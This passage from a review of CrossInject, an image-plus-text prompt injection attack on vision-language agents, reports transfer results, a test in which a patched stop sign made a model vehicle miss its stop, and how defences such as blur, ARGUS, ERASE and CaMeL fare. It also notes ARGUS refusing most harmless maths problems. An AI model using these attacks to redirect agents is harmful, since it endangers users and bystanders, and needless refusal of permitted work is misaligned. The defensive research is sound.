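The photo-description test used a loose standard for success: a language model scored how similar each answer was to the attacker's sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted. GPT-4o averaged 0.34, so many of its answers counted as successes must have only loosely resembled that sentence. In the question-answering test, where the attacker wanted the model to reply that none of the options was right, GPT-4o averaged 0.82. Ding and colleagues tested 100 images per task, then repeated the description test on 1,000 images with three of the models. The attack's success rate dropped to 64.7% on GPT-4o and 73.2% on Gemini, but barely changed on GPT-5.

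Ding and colleagues' results support CrossInject's decision to use a picture as the target. Removing the picture target cut success on GPT-4o from 74% to 22%, while removing the sentence's own feature vector as a target cut it only to 70%. The results don't support the simplest form of the idea, because an adapted version of Zhao and colleagues' attack, from which CrossInject took its generated target, never exceeded 3% on any of the four models. That version used one encoder at a time, whereas CrossInject uses four, so it isn't a direct test of CrossInject, which they did not run.

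In these tests, the four models described photos and answered questions. They weren't working as agents, with a system prompt telling them to keep to a role or tools an attacker could misuse. The experiment does show that an image computed entirely on open encoders can control what some commercial models write. The attack almost always failed on Claude-4.5, so its success depends heavily on the model.

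### The vehicle test

CrossInject tested the attack on a model track with a vehicle called LIMO, which used Qwen2-VL to interpret the camera image and the commands. A plain command to accelerate along the road kept the vehicle from turning off at the stop sign in 4 of 10 runs. With an optimised command and a computed patch on the stop sign, the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs. In the run that the paper illustrates, the vehicle hit a traffic sign.

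With only ten runs per method, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. If the two methods were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one experiment in 17. The difference is more likely real than not, given the results on the other agents, but this test alone does not establish that.

It is also unclear what caused the difference, because the patch and the optimised command were tested together. The authors report no runs with only one of them, and none with a meaningless patch of the same shape. A patch that only made the stop sign harder to recognise could have had the same effect.

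The malicious order came as the user's own command, so the test also does not show whether a stranger could use a doctored sign to redirect a vehicle whose user had asked for an ordinary trip.

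## Which defences reduce it

Wang and colleagues tried two simple defences against CrossInject, one for text and one for images, and neither stopped it. They tested the defences on sentiment analysis with the attacker's request planted in a local document, where the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time without a defence.

### The paper's own tests

The text defence, sandwich prompting, restates the trusted instructions after any material an attacker may have written. *Render Before Reading* (2026) likens it to reminders people get about phishing. In the CrossInject test, the document itself contained the reminder of the agent's role.

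The image defence was a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 9 by 9 pixel square around it. This removes fine detail, which may include the perturbation. The authors borrowed the technique from work on jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model) because they knew of no defence designed for injection through images.

| Agent and model | No defence | Reminder | Blur | Both |
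|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecipeMaster, Qwen2-VL | 97.0% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 85.7% |
| RecipeMaster, Phi-3.5-vision | 90.0% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 83.7% |
| PoetryGenius, Qwen2-VL | 84.0% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| PoetryGenius, Phi-3.5-vision | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 71.0% |
| Mean | 90.3% | 83.6% | 87.5% | 81.4% |

The reminder lowered the success rate by 6.7 points on average, and more than half of the total reduction came from one agent, RecipeMaster on Qwen2-VL. The reminder's position may have weakened it. These agents read external data before the user's command, so the attacker's optimised text came after the reminder.

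Blur lowered the average attack success rate by only 2.8 points and had no effect on two of the four pairs. Leaving out the altered image brought success down to 71.9%, so blur removed about 15% of what the image part contributes. CrossInject's explanation is that blurring, unlike a reminder, gives the agent no information about its proper task. That would explain why even a perfectly cleaned photo leaves the agent vulnerable, but not why the blurred photo kept most of its effect. A likelier reason is that enough of the perturbation lies in coarse patterns, which a blur preserves.

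Using both defences was not reliably better than using one. On the two Qwen2-VL agents, the combination did slightly worse than the reminder alone, and over half of its total benefit came from PoetryGenius on Phi-3.5-vision.

A defence that neutralised both the image and the optimised command would still leave the request in the document, and these agents obeyed that request 49.2% of the time even without optimisation. A developer who checks only for strange pixels and strange strings would therefore miss unoptimised requests.

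The authors did not measure whether the agents still wrote good recipes and poems with the defences on, and blurring a photo might well make ingredients harder to identify. They also didn't test the reminder against the plain request, so it is unclear whether the reminder counteracted the optimised text or just made the agents less likely to follow instructions in documents. They mention adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples of attacks, only as future work.

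None of the later results below comes from running the complete CrossInject attack. Their relevance to it depends on which part of the attack a defence would affect: the photo, the command or the planted request.

### Cleaning the image

Yang and colleagues tested five defences on their own image-only attack. The most effective was SmoothVLM, which makes several copies of the image, hides random parts of each, and pools the model's answers. A perturbation may need most of its pixels to work, so hiding some could disable it while usually leaving an object such as a sheep recognisable.

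Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 90% to 96% of attempts on four of the five models in one image collection. SmoothVLM kept the success rate below 10% on all five models and all three collections, with an average of 2.9%. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, left the rate at an average of 15.1%. Small random rotations and random resizing each left it at about 24%. DPS was the weakest defence, at 31.2%. It shows the model part of the image and uses a correction prompt to guide the final answer.

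These reductions are far larger than the effect of blur on CrossInject, but the two tests are hard to compare because damaging the perturbation is enough to defeat an image-only attack, while CrossInject would still have its command and its planted request. If SmoothVLM removed the perturbation completely, CrossInject's success rate against these agents would probably fall to roughly 72%, the rate without the image part.

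SmoothVLM also has to run the model several times for each answer. Pooling the outputs is easiest when the answer is a single word, as it was here, and it is less obvious how to pool longer answers such as poems. The main results don't include accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't show how much masking reduces accuracy in ordinary use.

### Changing the model

A defence can also act on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from an input. *ARGUS* recorded activations for answers that obeyed the user and answers that obeyed an injected instruction. A linear classifier, which scores an activation by a weighted sum, could tell the two apart almost perfectly in most layers. The models evidently represent whose instruction they are following, even when that instruction was injected.

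ARGUS uses this score to correct the model as it writes. Let *a* be the activation, *w* the classifier's weights and *b* a constant. A positive value of *w*·*a* + *b* means that the model is following the attacker. For each token after the first, ARGUS replaces *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − *αw*, where *α* = max(0, (*w*·*a* + *b* + *τ*) / ‖*w*‖²)

This is the smallest push that brings the score down to −*τ*, on the user's side by a safety margin *τ*. If the score is already that low, *α* is zero. The first token gets a push of fixed size to start the answer in the right direction. A separate classifier switches the steering on only when it detects an injection. If the model still seems to be obeying the attacker, a final classifier replaces the answer with a refusal.

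On Qwen2-VL, the model family used in two of the CrossInject agents, ARGUS reduced how often the model followed instructions in images from 25.1% to 0.1% and added about 3 milliseconds per sample. Accuracy on the user's own question rose from 30.9% to 46.3% under attack, close to the 49.6% that the model achieved on clean images. The same experiment included adversarial training, which CrossInject suggests as a defence. It reduced the rate of following instructions in images to 2.3%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 40.7%.

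The instructions in these images were visible black text on a white block beside the picture. A classifier trained to detect such text might not flag a perturbed photo that contains no words. ARGUS also steers towards the user's instruction, which is the wrong direction if the attacker has written part of it.

*Erase the Injected Region* retested ARGUS, which again blocked nearly all the attacks. But the version trained on images also refused 82.9% of the harmless school maths problems in GSM8K. The original evaluation was unlikely to reveal this because its clean test questions resembled the training questions.

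The retest also introduced ERASE, a defence that retrains the model. A frozen copy of the original model gets each attacked image with the injected text blanked out, while the copy being trained gets the image with the text intact. The second copy learns to give each possible next token the same probability as the first does, and so learns to answer as if the injection weren't there. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way followed none of the injected instructions in the image test and answered 54.1% of the user's questions correctly, slightly more than the undefended model did on clean images. It also did about as well as the original on the maths problems.

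Training with ERASE requires knowing which region to blank out, but CrossInject's perturbation covers the whole photo. In a side experiment, the frozen copy received the original clean image instead of the blanked one, and the trained model again followed no injected instructions. A developer might be able to defend against CrossInject by pairing perturbed photos with their originals in the same way, but the study tested only visible text.

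### Warnings and detectors

Changing the prompt takes less work than changing the model, but it gives poor protection. *MobileInject* tested five prompt-level defences on a phone agent that received the same readable instruction as both image and text. Without a defence, the attacker achieved their goal in 83.3% of cases. Sandwich prompting reduced this to 73.1%, a drop not much larger than the one in the CrossInject test. Marking off untrusted data with delimiters didn't help.

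The most effective of the five defences had the agent reason about safety in set steps, but attacks still succeeded 70.4% of the time. The test used 108 related cases, so even that improvement could be due to chance. In one run the agent spotted the risk and refused, but then failed to do what the user had asked.

*Render Before Reading* proposes turning untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. The reasoning is that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text, so they should be less inclined to obey words in an image. The method reduced attack success on all ten vision-language models in the study, with little loss of ordinary performance. It is relevant to CrossInject because it targets the planted request, which the image defences don't address. However, the optimised command would still arrive as text from the user, and a developer can't turn that text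 into a picture without also weakening the user's real instructions.

A second model can also inspect the input first. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) gave vision-language models a few worked examples and asked them to look for adversarial noise in a screenshot, read its contents separately, and then check whether the two fit together. The test used 500 web pages altered by WebInject, an attack that, like CrossInject's image part, influences the model through hidden pixel changes. Gemini-2.0-Flash flagged 99.8% of the pages, Doubao-seed-1.6-flash 83.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 67.0%. With a general prompt that didn't separate noise from content, the rates fell to 66.2%, 11.8% and 10.2%.

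Those figures are impressive for perturbations, but the reported false-alarm rate of zero is weak evidence. The 500 harmless images came from a pool of 1,072, of which 1,000 were photos of yoga poses, so a detector could have separated them from the attacked images just by telling photos from web pages. The prompt also contains the guidance that real websites have flat, clean colours and that texture usually indicates an attack. That is reasonable for screenshots, but a photo of chopped vegetables is full of texture, so the detector would need different instructions and a new test before anyone could rely on it for RecipeMaster.

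### Limiting what the agent can do

A developer can also assume that some attacks will fool the model, and restrict what happens next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits an agent's work between two language models. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes it, one model plans the work and never receives what the tools return, while the other processes the untrusted material but makes no decisions. A planted request therefore never reaches the planning model.

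A layer of software outside both models then checks each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that ordinary permissions aren't enough, because if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected prompt can make it send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's checks also depend on where the data came from, so a policy can allow email in general but block a message that would send private records to an address found on a web page.

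The guarantee covers the agent's plan. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to multi-agent systems, untrusted data can't add a step to the plan, but it can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, if the plan runs one query when a tool returns a certain value and another query otherwise, whoever controls that value chooses the query.

Separating the planner from the reader doesn't stop false content from making the answer wrong. If RecipeMaster worked this way and read a web page with a false cooking time, the plan would be correct and every tool call would be permitted, but the user would get a bad recipe. Software can recognise an unauthorised payment by its recipient or amount. It has no comparable rule for a false sentence, and it can't block text outright because the agent has to write answers. The tasks in CrossInject's main experiments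 produce only text, so a policy on tool calls would have nothing to block. Separating the planner from the reader could still help by keeping the planted request away from the planner.

However, CaMeL's planner trusts the user's command, so CaMeL protects less against CrossInject's full attacker than against someone who has only altered a web page or photo.

Checking a decision before acting on it is a looser version of the same idea. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) perturbed product images so that shopping agents ignored the user's price limit. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time when they could compute it on the target model itself. Vision encoders built to resist perturbations lowered this rate only partly. Adding a verification step before the agent acted brought it below 10%, though the agent still made some mistakes on unaltered images, where its accuracy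 was in the high 80s.

A price limit is easy to verify because the check only compares two numbers. The CrossInject vehicle would be harder to protect, because a check on whether it may keep driving has to recognise the stop sign, where the attacker put the patch. A check that uses the same camera and a similar encoder could repeat the first mistake, so it would be more useful to check against another source, such as a map.

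### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which researchers prepared without regard to the defence. This is an easier test than deployment, where attackers can study the defence and try again when an attempt fails. A low success rate against a fixed attack may mean only that the defence happens to catch some feature of that particular attack.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They put harmless-looking pop-ups on copies of ten websites, with buttons that led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a file download. In the adaptive version, the attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise the pop-up over up to ten rounds. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against four of the defences, for an agent that sees only screenshots and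 for one that also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields.

| Defence | Screenshot agent: fixed | Screenshot agent: adaptive | Browser agent: fixed | Browser agent: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
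| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 92.0% of the time on the first agent and 89.3% on the second. SnapGuard appeared strong only when the attacker didn't take it into account. Adapting the attack weakened DeAction less than SnapGuard on the browser agent, but DeAction had blocked few attacks there even before the attacker adapted, and it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

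This benchmark didn't cover pixel perturbations, so its percentages don't carry over to CrossInject, but the same concern applies. CrossInject tested the reminder and the blur without letting the attack adapt to either, so even the small reductions it reports may be optimistic. ERASE acknowledges that it didn't test adaptive attacks, and the main ARGUS experiments used one fixed form of injected instruction.

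Developers can also adapt by retraining their detectors. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the attack's success rate fell to zero on both agents. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the browser agent, up from 1.1% for each. The comparison figures match those for the fixed pop-ups, so the zero success rate doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against an attacker who had studied it.
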